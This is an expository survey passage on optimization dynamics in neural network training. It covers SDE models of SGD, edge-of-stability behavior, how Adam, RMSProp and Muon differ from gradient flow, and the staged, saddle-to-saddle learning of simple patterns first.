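For SGD on a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature S, learning rate η, batch size B and constant per-example gradient variance v, the SDE predicts that the parameter's stationary variance is ηv/(2BS). The true variance is 5% larger than this prediction at ηS = 0.1, twice as large at ηS = 1, and 20 times as large at ηS = 1.9. When ηS reaches 2 or more, SGD diverges, but the SDE still predicts a finite variance. The linear scaling rule fails for the same reason, since raising η and B in proportion keeps η/B fixed but moves ηS toward 2.

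### Where the equation holds

When each batch is the whole training set, the SDE has no noise and reduces to gradient flow, which fails at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that any full account of SGD has to reproduce the edge of stability as its full-batch case. The SDE cannot do this, so it can be accurate only when batches are small enough for noise to matter more than the finite step size.

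Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a way to test this on real networks. Simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and its covariance at every small step. Their method instead replaces each SGD step with l steps of size η/l and makes each gradient noisier to compensate. It does this by combining the gradients of two batches with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2, which are 2 and −1 for l = 5. The weights add up to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares add up to l, which multiplies the variance by l. The noise per unit of flow time therefore stays the same as the steps shrink. At l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it converges to the SDE. If the results change with l, the SDE is a poor model of that run.

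For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and η = 0.8, validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every l up to 32. With batches of 1,024 and η = 6.4, which keeps the ratio of η to batch size the same, the curves converged to one that differed from SGD's.

Li and colleagues base their explanation on networks with normalization layers, where every step increases the weight norm. On average, a step adds η² times the sum of ‖∇L‖² and the total noise variance to the squared norm, but the SDE includes only the noise term. They proved that if ‖∇L‖² exceeds the noise variance once training has settled, SGD and the SDE must disagree by a factor of more than √2 in the squared weight norm, the squared gradient norm or the noise variance. One run with small batches is enough to estimate where this will happen.

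The Gaussian assumption seems to matter much less. In another of their experiments, SGD reached 89.4% test accuracy, and GD with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance as SGD's reached 89.3%. Full-batch GD without added noise reached 75.5%.

Adding the noise term to gradient flow leaves the error proportional to η, so Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the constants for linear regression. With the SDE above, the leading error in the average loss is the same as gradient flow's error for noiseless GD. When used to model SGD, gradient flow has this error plus terms for the missing noise. Those terms have the opposite sign, so for large batches the errors partly cancel and gradient flow is the most accurate of the models they compared.

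The batch size above which gradient flow is the best approximation depends on how long SGD spends fluctuating around the minimum. In a one-dimensional example, the threshold was three when SGD started at distance 1 from the minimum and 88 when it started at distance 0.1. Adding the gradient penalty of the modified loss to the SDE removes the leading error at any batch size. These results are for small η, and Ankirchner and Perko warn that they don't bound the error at a given learning rate.

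### Which solution the noise selects

In diagonal linear networks, noise has the same effect as starting from smaller weights. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this for an SDE whose noise imitates SGD's. With high probability the SDE converges to an exact fit, and this is the fit that gradient flow would select if the starting size for coefficient i were smaller by the factor

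exp(−2η · mᵢ · ∫L ds)

where mᵢ is the mean square of input i and the integral adds up the loss over the whole run. Smaller starting weights favor sparser solutions, so a run whose loss falls slowly gains more from the noise. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 inputs, of which five mattered, the test error of SGD was more than ten times lower than that of GD for some starting sizes. The result agrees with the finite-step formula of Even and colleagues, whose factors of 1 − η²gᵢ² multiply out to roughly this exponential when η is small and SGD draws one example at a time.

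Noise can also change the direction from which training approaches a solution. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studied linear regression with more weights than examples, where GD and SGD both converge to the minimum-norm fit. For example, with two orthogonal training inputs of squared lengths 2 and 1 and η = 0.95, one-example SGD multiplies the error on the example it draws by −0.9 for the long input or 0.05 for the short one. Full-batch GD averages the two gradients, so it multiplies the errors by 0.05 and 0.525 at every step. After 20 steps, SGD has drawn each example about ten times. About 35% of its error on the long input remains and almost none on the short one, whereas nearly all of GD's remaining error is on the short input. This difference matters when training stops early but disappears at convergence.

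Noise in the labels has a more lasting effect, because it doesn't fade as the network fits the data. Suppose the target of the earlier two-weight network is 1 + ε, with a new random ε of variance σ² at every step. Each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², but the residual r now contains ε. Even when ab = 1, r² averages σ², so a² − b² keeps shrinking until the weights are equal, which is the flattest minimum. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the difference halves in at most about 280 steps. The SDE reproduces this drift. Applied to this network, it gives

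d(a² − b²)/ds = −ησ²(a² − b²)

Pesme and colleagues cite a more general result, in which label noise penalizes the squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the two-weight network, that quantity is a² + b², the sharpness of the minimum.

Label noise doesn't always lead to flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the modified loss for small-step SGD, which implies that SGD picks the minimum where batch gradients vary least. In deep linear networks, this is the flattest minimum if the label noise is equally strong in every output. If it isn't, the minimum SGD picks can be much sharper. For a two-layer network that copies two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, their formula gives a sharpness, measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, of 8 with equal noise, which is the lowest possible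 value, and 18.7 if one output has 99% of the noise variance. Large weights leading to the less noisy output add curvature but hardly any gradient noise, so the modified loss barely penalizes them. Xu and colleagues also found that uneven label noise produced sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers, and that switching to full-batch GD stopped the drift toward sharper solutions.

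Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe how minibatch noise can attract training to simpler subnetworks. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, their gradients are zero on every batch, so the weights stay at zero. Two identical neurons likewise stay identical. Noise can pull the weights toward such states even when descending the average loss would move them away.

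A single weight x near zero shows this. Suppose the batch gradient is hx, where ηh is −0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average of h is negative, so zero is a maximum of the average loss and gradient flow moves away from it. SGD multiplies x by 1.9 on half its steps and by 0.3 on the other half. A typical pair of steps multiplies x by 0.57, so x shrinks to zero in almost every run. The average over all runs grows, but only because of a few very large values. The SDE also reproduces this collapse, which occurs in that model when η times the variance of h is more than twice the absolute value of h's average. Chen and colleagues found vanishing and redundant neurons in trained image classifiers, and they argue that collapse helps explain why a long early period at a high learning rate improves generalization.

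### The edge of stochastic stability

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss levels off well below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that settles at 2/η. If g is the gradient on a random batch and H is the Hessian of the loss on that same batch, they define

Batch Sharpness = (average of gᵀHg) / (average of ‖g‖²)

A step of −ηg changes the loss on its own batch by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. Averaged over batches, this change is zero when Batch Sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, steps increase that loss on average. Andreyev and Beneventano also proved that if Batch Sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

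In their experiments on image classifiers, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size. A constant level doesn't prove instability, because noisy SGD fluctuates even in a gently curved valley, so they also changed the settings partway through training. Reducing the batch size doesn't itself change the full loss or its sharpness, but it pushed Batch Sharpness above 2/η and set off a catapult. If the fluctuations had been harmless, they would only have become somewhat larger.

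The same weight x, with batch gradient hx, shows how noise lowers the limit on the full loss's curvature. If h has mean a and variance v, each SGD step multiplies the average of x² by (1 − ηa)² + η²v. With a positive, the average shrinks only if

a + v/a < 2/η

With full batches, v is zero and the usual limit a < 2/η applies. With smaller batches, v/a counts toward the same limit, so a has to be lower. The SDE gives the condition v/a < 2/η, which accounts for the noise but not for the finite step size. Continuous-time models of full-batch training also leave out the effect of step size.

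Andreyev and Beneventano argue that standard SDEs cannot predict where SGD ends up because they ignore how the Hessian varies between batches. When they added isotropic or diagonal Gaussian noise to GD, the sharpness still rose to about 2/η. It settled lower when they gave the training examples random Gaussian weights. This experiment is evidence against isotropic and diagonal noise more than against the SDE's covariance. If the random weights have the same means and covariances as in minibatch sampling, the weighted gradient is Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as SGD's gradient, as the SDE assumes.

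Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilization argument to predict how far the sharpness S of the full loss stays below 2/η. Noise of variance σ² along the top eigenvector keeps the oscillation going, so its average squared size can remain steady only if S is low enough to damp it. That size also has to be large enough to cancel progressive sharpening. Solving the two conditions together gives

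2/η − S ≈ ησ²‖∇S‖² / (4α)

where α is the strength of progressive sharpening, −∇L·∇S. For the earlier loss ½cx² − αc with η = 0.01 and α = 200, gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 would lower the average curvature from 200 to about 187.5. Halving the batch size doubles σ² and therefore the gap, if nothing else changes. In real networks something else does seem to change, because Andreyev and Beneventano found no fixed power law between the gap and the batch size. They found that the final sharpness also depends on the path that training took.

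Momentum makes the limit depend even more on batch size. With full batches, a momentum coefficient μ raises the limit to 2(1 + μ)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that with small batches, Batch Sharpness instead levels off at about 2(1 − μ)/η. For μ = 0.9 and η = 0.004, the two values are 950 and 50. The one-weight condition becomes

a/(1 + μ) + v/(a(1 − μ)) < 2/η

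so momentum loosens the part of the limit that comes from finite steps and tightens the part that comes from noise. When noise dominates, momentum has the same effect on stability as raising the learning rate to η/(1 − μ). In the experiments, plain SGD at that higher rate settled at about the same sharpness, but the weights followed a different path. "Small" meant batches of at most 16 from a training set of 8,000 images, and ordinary CIFAR-10 training often falls between the two limits.

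All this evidence on Batch Sharpness comes from image classification with fairly small networks.

### Training that uses each example once

Most of the evidence that noise improves the final network comes from training that makes many passes over the same data. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared this with single-pass training for image classifiers and for GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually did better. With fresh data, large batches did better throughout when runs were compared at the same number of steps. (The ImageNet runs only imitated fresh data, with ten passes over randomly altered images.)

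Vyas and colleagues then asked whether noise had led the small-batch runs to learn different functions. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to 512 partway through. The loss dropped quickly, then followed a time-shifted version of the loss curve from a run that had used 512 from the start. They also compared the models' predicted probabilities on test data. Soon after the switch, the difference between the model and a large-batch model with the same loss was no greater than the difference between two large-batch models with different random seeds. Vyas and colleagues conclude that single-pass SGD takes noisy steps along the path of noiseless gradient descent, at least in terms of the function learned.

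This is strong evidence against assuming that results about noise in repeated-data training, including the selection of sparse solutions in diagonal networks, also hold for training on fresh data. One possible reason is that fewer functions fit a large supply of fresh data equally well, so noise has less influence on which one training finds. The drift from label noise could still occur, because in the two-weight network it changes the weights without changing the function.

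The predictions match on average over ordinary test data, so the comparison could miss differences on rare inputs, and variation between random seeds is a fairly loose standard for judging a match. The runs suggest that a theory of single-pass training can often leave out minibatch noise. They don't suggest that it can also replace discrete steps with gradient flow, because they compared batch sizes at the same finite learning rate.

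Large language model pretraining resembles the single-pass case. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) describes it as typically one epoch over a large corpus and cites the finding of Vyas and colleagues. Noise still affects how efficiently such training runs. The average squared length of a batch gradient is the sum of two terms, ‖∇L‖² and the single-example variance divided by the batch size B. The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which the two are equal. Researchers use it to estimate the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches speed up training only by using more data. The adaptive batching paper cites 2026 work that found this estimate unreliable and measured the critical batch size directly, by branching a training run into several with different batch sizes.

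Batch size can affect which optimizer works. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that plain SGD can compete with Adam on language models of GPT-2 scale if batches are small and the momentum and gradient clipping are well tuned. Its proposed explanation relies on SDEs, which researchers have also derived for Adam. These results concern how well and how fast a model trains, so they don't conflict with the finding that noise barely changes the function learned.

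There is also a theoretical case for starting from gradient flow. *From Gradient Flow on Population Loss to Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Sekhari, Kale and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which SGD on fresh examples succeeds whenever the flow does. If the flow reaches the lowest possible loss at a known rate, some potential function decreases along its path at or above a rate set by the remaining loss. SGD then succeeds if the potential doesn't curve too sharply and the sizes of the gradient and the noise are both bounded by functions of the loss. With a suitable step size, SGD's remaining loss after T steps is at most about 1/√T, with probability at least 0.7.

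The proof doesn't require SGD to stay near the flow's path, so it guarantees a low loss but not the same solution. Some form of the extra conditions is necessary. For any number of steps, Sekhari and colleagues construct a convex loss with a single minimum that gradient flow approaches at a guaranteed rate. On this loss, GD from some nearby starting point fails to get within 0.1 of the lowest loss in that many steps, whatever its step size.

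## Adaptive and matrix-based optimizers

SGD multiplies every component of the gradient by the same learning rate, but the optimizers used to train most large models do not. RMSProp and Adam set a separate step size for each weight, and Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. Like SGD, these optimizers approach a smooth flow as their steps shrink, but that flow is generally not gradient flow. A theorem about gradient flow can therefore fail for them at every learning rate, however small.

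### The update rules

Let g be the gradient at the current weights, and take squares, square roots and divisions separately for each weight. RMSProp keeps a moving average v of the squared gradient and divides by its square root:

v(next) = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w(next) = w − ηg / (√v(next) + ε)

The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam adds momentum by averaging the gradient too:

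m(next) = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w(next) = w − ηm(next) / (√v(next) + ε)

With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers about 10 steps and v about 1,000. Most versions of Adam also correct both averages for having started at zero. Sign descent keeps no averages and moves every weight by the same amount:

w(next) = w − η·sign(g)

Muon works on a whole weight matrix W. It averages the gradient matrix into M, much as Adam does, and factors the average as M = UΣVᵀ. This is the singular value decomposition, in which U and V hold directions and Σ holds the singular values, the strengths of M along those directions. Muon then drops the strengths:

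W(next) = W − ηUVᵀ

In practice Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, and Adam often trains the parameters that are not matrices.

### The wrong flow

For the loss ½w₁² + ½(0.01)w₂², the gradients at w₁ = w₂ = 1 are 1 and 0.01. With η = 0.1, a gradient descent step from this point moves the weights by 0.1 and 0.001. Adam's first step, with bias correction and a negligible ε, moves both by 0.1, because m/√v is then g/|g|.

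Lowering η does not bring back the ratio of 100 to 1. If β₁ and β₂ stay fixed, the averages still cover 10 and 1,000 steps, but the weights move less and less during those steps. The gradient is nearly constant over that time, so m approaches g and √v approaches |g|. Full-batch Adam and RMSProp therefore tend to the flow

dw/ds = −sign(∇L)

The sign flow goes in a straight line from the start to the minimum. When w₁ reaches 0.5, w₂ is also 0.5, but on the gradient-flow curve it is still 0.993. This gap doesn't depend on η, so it is separate from discretization error. Sign descent with η = 0.3 follows the straight line until both weights are at 0.1, then jumps between −0.2 and 0.1 forever. A smaller η shrinks the jumps, but the path still approaches the sign flow rather than the gradient flow.

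Muon's limit is a flow along −UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is now the singular value decomposition of the gradient itself. This flow can differ sharply from the sign flow. For example, a gradient matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) has singular values 1.99 and 0.01. The sign flow moves all four weights at the same speed, so it moves only along the stronger singular direction. For Muon, UVᵀ is the identity matrix, so the two diagonal weights move and the other two stay still, although their gradients are 0.99. Muon moves as far along the weak direction as along the strong one, which can change the order in which a network learns the parts of a task.

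*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) treats these methods as forms of steepest descent that differ in the norm used to measure a step. GD takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Sign descent instead limits the largest change in any one weight (the max-norm), and Muon limits the largest singular value of the update (the spectral norm).

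Changing the flow changes the conservation laws and the endpoint. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², both gradients are positive at a = 2, b = 1, so the sign flow lowers a and b at the same speed. It therefore conserves a − b instead of a² − b², which gradient flow conserves. It ends near a = 1.62, b = 0.62, where the sharpness is 3, compared with 3.61 at the end of gradient flow. Muon has the same continuous-time limit as sign descent here because each weight is a 1×1 matrix.

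The sign flow only roughly describes ordinary Adam. At η = 0.001, 1,000 steps can move a weight by about 1, and the gradient may change a lot over that distance. If β₁ and β₂ approach 1 as η shrinks, so that the averages always cover the same amount of flow time, the limit is dw/ds = −m/√v, with m and v following g and g² at fixed rates. Adam approaches gradient flow in the special case where ε is much larger than the gradients, because it then divides every component by nearly the same number.

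### Corrections for small steps and noise

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* works out the counterpart of GD's modified loss. For full-batch Adam with a negligible ε, the source of the correction is that m and v describe past gradients, which are on average β₁/(1 − β₁) and β₂/(1 − β₂) steps old. Expanding to first order in these delays gives

dw/dt = −(η/|∇L|)[∇L + ηκ∇‖∇L‖₁], with κ = β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

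where one unit of time is one step and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. At the common settings κ is 9 − 999 = −990. GD's correction penalizes large gradients, but this one has the opposite sign and works against reducing them. If a weight's gradient is shrinking, v still contains the larger old values, so the weight moves by less than η per step. The correction turns into a penalty if the gradients are small compared with ε, or if β₁ is larger than β₂.

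At η = 0.001, ηκ is about −1, so the correction is not small. The expansion is reliable only if the gradient changes little over 1,000 steps, so it cannot describe training in which the gradient keeps changing sign.

With minibatches, v also includes gradient noise. Suppose this noise is much larger than the gradient, with standard deviation σ for one training example and σ/√B for a batch of B. Then √v is about σ/√B, and a step moves each weight by η√B·∇L/σ on average, plus a random part of size about η. If σ is the same for both weights in the example above, w₁ again moves 100 times as fast as w₂. The sign flow is therefore the limit of Adam with low noise, and heavy noise can make Adam behave more like SGD.

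The same estimate leads to a scaling rule. If B quadruples, the same data takes a quarter as many steps. Doubling η then keeps both the total average movement and the total variance the same, whereas the linear rule for SGD would quadruple η. Both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ must also quadruple so that the averages cover the same number of examples. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues derived this square-root rule from SDE models of RMSProp and Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022). They proved that the models are correct approximations and confirmed the rule in experiments on vision and language models.

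The choice of limit also matters for adaptive methods. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) finds two ways to scale the memory with η. One keeps the squared full gradient in the equation for v, and the other agrees with the square-root rule. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a scaling rule can leave an SDE for RMSProp unchanged but still change the process by altering the average's starting value. It recommends rules that preserve a useful property, such as a bound on the expected loss.

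### The adaptive edge of stability

If v were frozen, RMSProp would be GD with a fixed step size for each weight. On a parabola with curvature S, each step would multiply the displacement by 1 − ηS/√v, so the stability limit applies to the rescaled curvature S/√v. With many weights, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and D is the diagonal matrix of the divisors √v + ε. This limit is 2/η for RMSProp. Adam's limit is higher because the averaging in m shrinks a gradient that alternates in sign by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). For β₁ = 0.9, the factor is 19 and the limit is 38/η.

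Because v changes during training, RMSProp reaches its stability limit even on a parabola, where GD has no such mechanism. As x approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks and so does v, so the step size η/√v grows until x starts to jump across the minimum. Larger jumps raise v again. The two effects balance when x alternates between η/2 and −η/2, whatever the curvature S. At those points √v is Sη/2, so S/√v is exactly 2/η.

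Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested how well the analysis with v frozen applies to neural networks. They took v from the middle of an Adam run and trained the network again with v fixed at that value. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, and the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising too, as it does under GD. With ordinary Adam, the preconditioned sharpness also leveled off at 38/η, but the raw sharpness kept rising. The preconditioned sharpness also leveled off in convolutional and residual networks, and around the corresponding limits for eight adaptive optimizers.

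A close look at 200 steps shows how the preconditioned sharpness can return below its limit of 38/η without a fall in the raw sharpness. At a small learning rate, crossing the limit set off an oscillation whose large gradients raised v until the preconditioned sharpness was back below the limit. At a larger learning rate, the raw sharpness fell as well, much as in a catapult. Accordingly, Adam ended at sharper minima when η or β₂ was small, and at sharper minima than GD with momentum for the same training speed.

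The rule that training cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η does not carry over to Adam. Adam's stability limit depends on v, which depends on recent gradients, so a solution's curvature alone is not enough to rule it out.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and transformers on English–German translation, using minibatches, which is closer to practice than most work on the edge of stability. With batches of 10,240, the transformers' preconditioned sharpness rose to the limit of 38/η, then fell with it as the learning rate η increased during warmup. With batches of 1,024, the sharpness stayed somewhat lower, similar to the effect of batch size on SGD.

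### The central flow of RMSProp

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* begins with a simpler optimizer, which divides every gradient component by the same √v, where v averages ‖∇L‖². At the edge of stability ηS/√v equals 2, so the actual step size η/√v is 2/S, the largest stable step for GD at the current weights. Substituting it into the flow gives

dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

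where σ² is again the variance of the oscillation. The learning rate η no longer sets the step size directly. It appears only in σ², which grows with η and so controls how strongly the oscillation pushes toward lower sharpness. When β₂ is zero, σ² is about η²/4, which matches the cycle between η/2 and −η/2 on the parabola.

RMSProp itself has one v per weight, and its central flow is

dw/dt = −(η/√v)[∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩]

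dv/dt = ((1 − β₂)/β₂)[(∇L)² + (4v/η²)·diag(Σ) − v]

As in GD's central flow, Σ is the covariance of the oscillation, and it takes whatever value keeps the preconditioned sharpness within its limit. The diag(Σ) term is the part of the squared gradient that comes from the oscillation.

In experiments, v usually settled at a value that depends only on the current weights. Write P for the diagonal matrix with entries √v/η, the inverses of the step sizes. The settled P minimizes

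tr(P) + (1/η²)·∇Lᵀ P⁻¹ ∇L, subject to all eigenvalues of P⁻¹H being at most 2

The first term favors the stable step sizes with the largest harmonic mean. The second slows training, but shrinks as η grows. So RMSProp adapts to the Hessian, although it only computes gradients. For the loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01, it ends up with step sizes of 2 and 200, whereas GD could use at most 2 for both. This works because each curvature belongs to a single weight. If the Hessian has rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), both step sizes come out near 1 when η is large, and RMSProp moves along the flat direction no faster than GD could.

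RMSProp trains fast partly because it adapts its steps and partly because it penalizes curvature. When the researchers removed the curvature penalty from the flow but kept the adaptive steps, the loss fell more slowly over the long run, because the weights moved into sharper regions where only small steps are stable. They call the benefit of the penalty "acceleration via regularization". A higher η often slows progress at first, but it leads to flatter regions that allow larger steps. Damian (2026), in *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows*, describes controlling this penalty as the main role of η. The penalty is consistent with the rise in raw sharpness under Adam, since curvature can rise despite a penalty and still be lower than it would be without one.

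The RMSProp flow was somewhat less accurate than the GD flow, and it should fail when β₂ is close to zero, because v then changes too fast to be treated as frozen. It also leaves out momentum. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) adds momentum by treating two consecutive values of the pair (w, m) as the ends of the rod, since w and m reverse together. The average v needs no rod because squaring the gradients removes their sign changes. The resulting equations followed Adam and seven related optimizers much more closely than flows without oscillation did.

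### Curvature along the gradient

The preconditioned sharpness can mislead. If a weight's gradient is almost zero, its v decays and its rescaled curvature becomes enormous, but the weight hardly moves, so nothing becomes unstable. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, instead measure the rescaled curvature along the direction of the rescaled gradient:

active curvature = η · (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) · (gᵀD⁻¹HD⁻¹g) / (gᵀD⁻¹g)

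The stability limit is 2 for every β₁ with these constants. Without momentum, a step raises the loss if and only if this quantity, with H suitably averaged along the step, exceeds 2.

In a fully connected network trained with η = 0.001 and no momentum, the preconditioned sharpness on the same scale was typically 3.35, while the active curvature was 2.02. With β₁ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, these values were 5.07 and 1.97. The active curvature also stayed near 2 for eight of ten Adam variants. An LSTM trained with β₁ = 0.9 was an exception, at 1.47.

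Fong and Yang explain this as the same negative feedback that operates on the parabola. When the active curvature is above 2, gradients grow, which raises v and lowers the active curvature. Below 2, the reverse happens. They prove a version of this for Adam with momentum on a quadratic loss that curves in one direction. At the common settings with a tiny ε, the active curvature cannot stay below about 1.99. It can stay above 2 on some trajectories, where momentum makes the weights converge even though the frozen system is unstable. For general losses, their theorem covers only the case without momentum.

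The theory also predicts gradient reversal. For an optimizer without momentum on a quadratic loss, the overlap between one gradient and the next, measured in the rescaled geometry, is 1 minus the active curvature. When the active curvature is 2, the overlap is −1, so the next gradient's component along the old gradient has the same size but the opposite sign. Fong and Yang saw consecutive gradients point in nearly opposite directions for long stretches in several kinds of network while the loss kept falling. In a small network trained without momentum, the loss at the midpoint between consecutive iterates was about half the loss at the iterates.

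The largest network tested was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, far more than the networks used to test the central flow. It was trained with full batches on only 64 text sequences, so the result shows that the oscillation occurs at that size but does not establish that it occurs in ordinary pretraining. The theory does not yet include minibatch noise.

### Stability limits for Muon

The stability limit for Muon is less settled. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a sharpness for any norm, based on the curvature along steps of unit length in that norm. In experiments with steepest descent under the max-norm and the spectral norm, this sharpness rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Muon as preconditioned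 gradient descent and finds that it remains stable above the limit that applies to Adam and RMSProp, but leaves Muon's exact limit open.

An eigenvalue may be a poor guide partly because Muon's steps have a fixed spectral norm, η. GD's steps grow with the gradient, so its unstable oscillations grow exponentially. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) adds that under most norms there is no single stability limit. The limit can depend on the direction of approach to a minimum, so at the same learning rate, training can converge from some starting points and diverge from others.

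### Which solution the optimizer selects

When a linear classifier starts from zero weights and trains on a single example, (1, 0.01), with a positive label, its gradient always points along the example. GD's weights therefore grow in the direction (1, 0.01), and Adam's grow in the direction (1, 1) if ε is negligible. On the new input (1, −2), their scores are proportional to 0.98 and −1, so the two classifiers give it opposite labels at every learning rate.

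Both directions maximize a margin, the smallest score the classifier gives to the correct side of any training example when its weights have norm 1. GD maximizes it for the Euclidean norm and Adam for the max-norm. According to Gronich and Vardi, papers from 2024 and 2025 proved that Adam does this on linear classifiers in general and that Muon maximizes the margin for the spectral norm.

Their own theorems extend these results to smooth homogeneous networks, such as deep linear networks and networks with squared ReLU units, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If the direction of the weights converges and the margin stays positive, the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. The norm is the largest absolute weight for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon. If Muon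 trains the matrices and Adam trains the rest, the norm combines the two and depends on the ratio of their learning rates.

These theorems correct the choice of flow but do not cover finite steps, because they describe continuous-time versions of Adam and Muon with a decaying learning rate. They also set ε to zero. In an earlier theorem, ε eventually dominates v, and Adam without momentum maximizes the Euclidean margin, as GD does. Which result is relevant depends on whether training stops before the gradients become as small as ε. Gronich and Vardi argue that it usually does.

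In tests of these predictions on small networks that sorted 2,048 handwritten digits into odd and even, normalized GD reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The runs continued until the loss was 10⁻⁸. Language-model pretraining never gets near that loss, because the same words can have many continuations. Transformers are also generally not homogeneous. For language models, the theorems are therefore better evidence that the choice of optimizer matters than of which solution each optimizer selects.

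Batch size can also change Adam's implicit bias, as *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows by comparing batches of one example with the full batch. Suppose two examples give one weight the gradients 1 and −0.9, and give another weight 0.05 both times. Both averages are 0.05, so full-batch Adam eventually moves the two weights equally fast. With one example per batch, √v is about 0.95 for the first weight and 0.05 for the second, so the first moves on average at only about 5% of the second's speed.

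Label noise also has a different long-run effect under Adam. In the two-weight network, it moves SGD toward the flattest minimum, where the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries is smallest. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that Adam settles only where the sum of the square roots of those entries is stationary along the set of minima. Diagonal entries of 2 and 2 have the same sum as 4 and 0, but their square roots sum to 2.83, compared with 2 for the second pair, so when both solutions are available, Adam's measure favors the one whose curvature is concentrated in fewer weights.

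## The claim that simple behavior is learned first

Many researchers expect neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency they call simplicity bias. If large models acquire abilities one at a time in a predictable order, developers can start testing for a dangerous ability shortly before they expect it to appear. They can also expect a model to follow crude rules before subtle ones. The claim is about the order of learning, so it doesn't imply that training ends at a simple solution.

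The order in which language models learn tasks looks regular. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 91 small tasks on saved checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. For each model, they recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the resulting orders was 0.81 (1 means identical orders). Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, and multistep arithmetic came near the end. Liu and colleagues suggest using such tasks to check whether a model is developing abilities earlier than expected.

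They did not test the effect of varying the optimizer. The developers of all four families used Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The standard mathematical explanation of staged learning, however, comes from gradient flow.

### Why gradient flow learns in stages

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the gradient-flow equations for a two-layer linear network, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs then splits the task into components. Each component links one input pattern to one output pattern, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

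From suitable starting weights the components do not interact. Each one behaves like the earlier two-weight network with a target of s, so its loss is ½(ab − s)². If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is far below s, it grows like exp(2st). Starting from a small value u₀, it reaches half of s at time

t = (1/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly with s, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. For u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a component of strength 4 is half learned at t = 1.9 and one of strength 1 at t = 6.9.

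For much of the time in between, the network has learned the strong component, but the weak one is still close to zero. The network is then near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, so the loss curve is almost flat. Training moves from one saddle to the next, adding a component each time, so researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. The function is simple at first in the sense that it has few components.

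Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and a network with tanh units, although they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem. The stages also require small starting weights, because there is hardly any wait if u₀ is already a sizable fraction of s.

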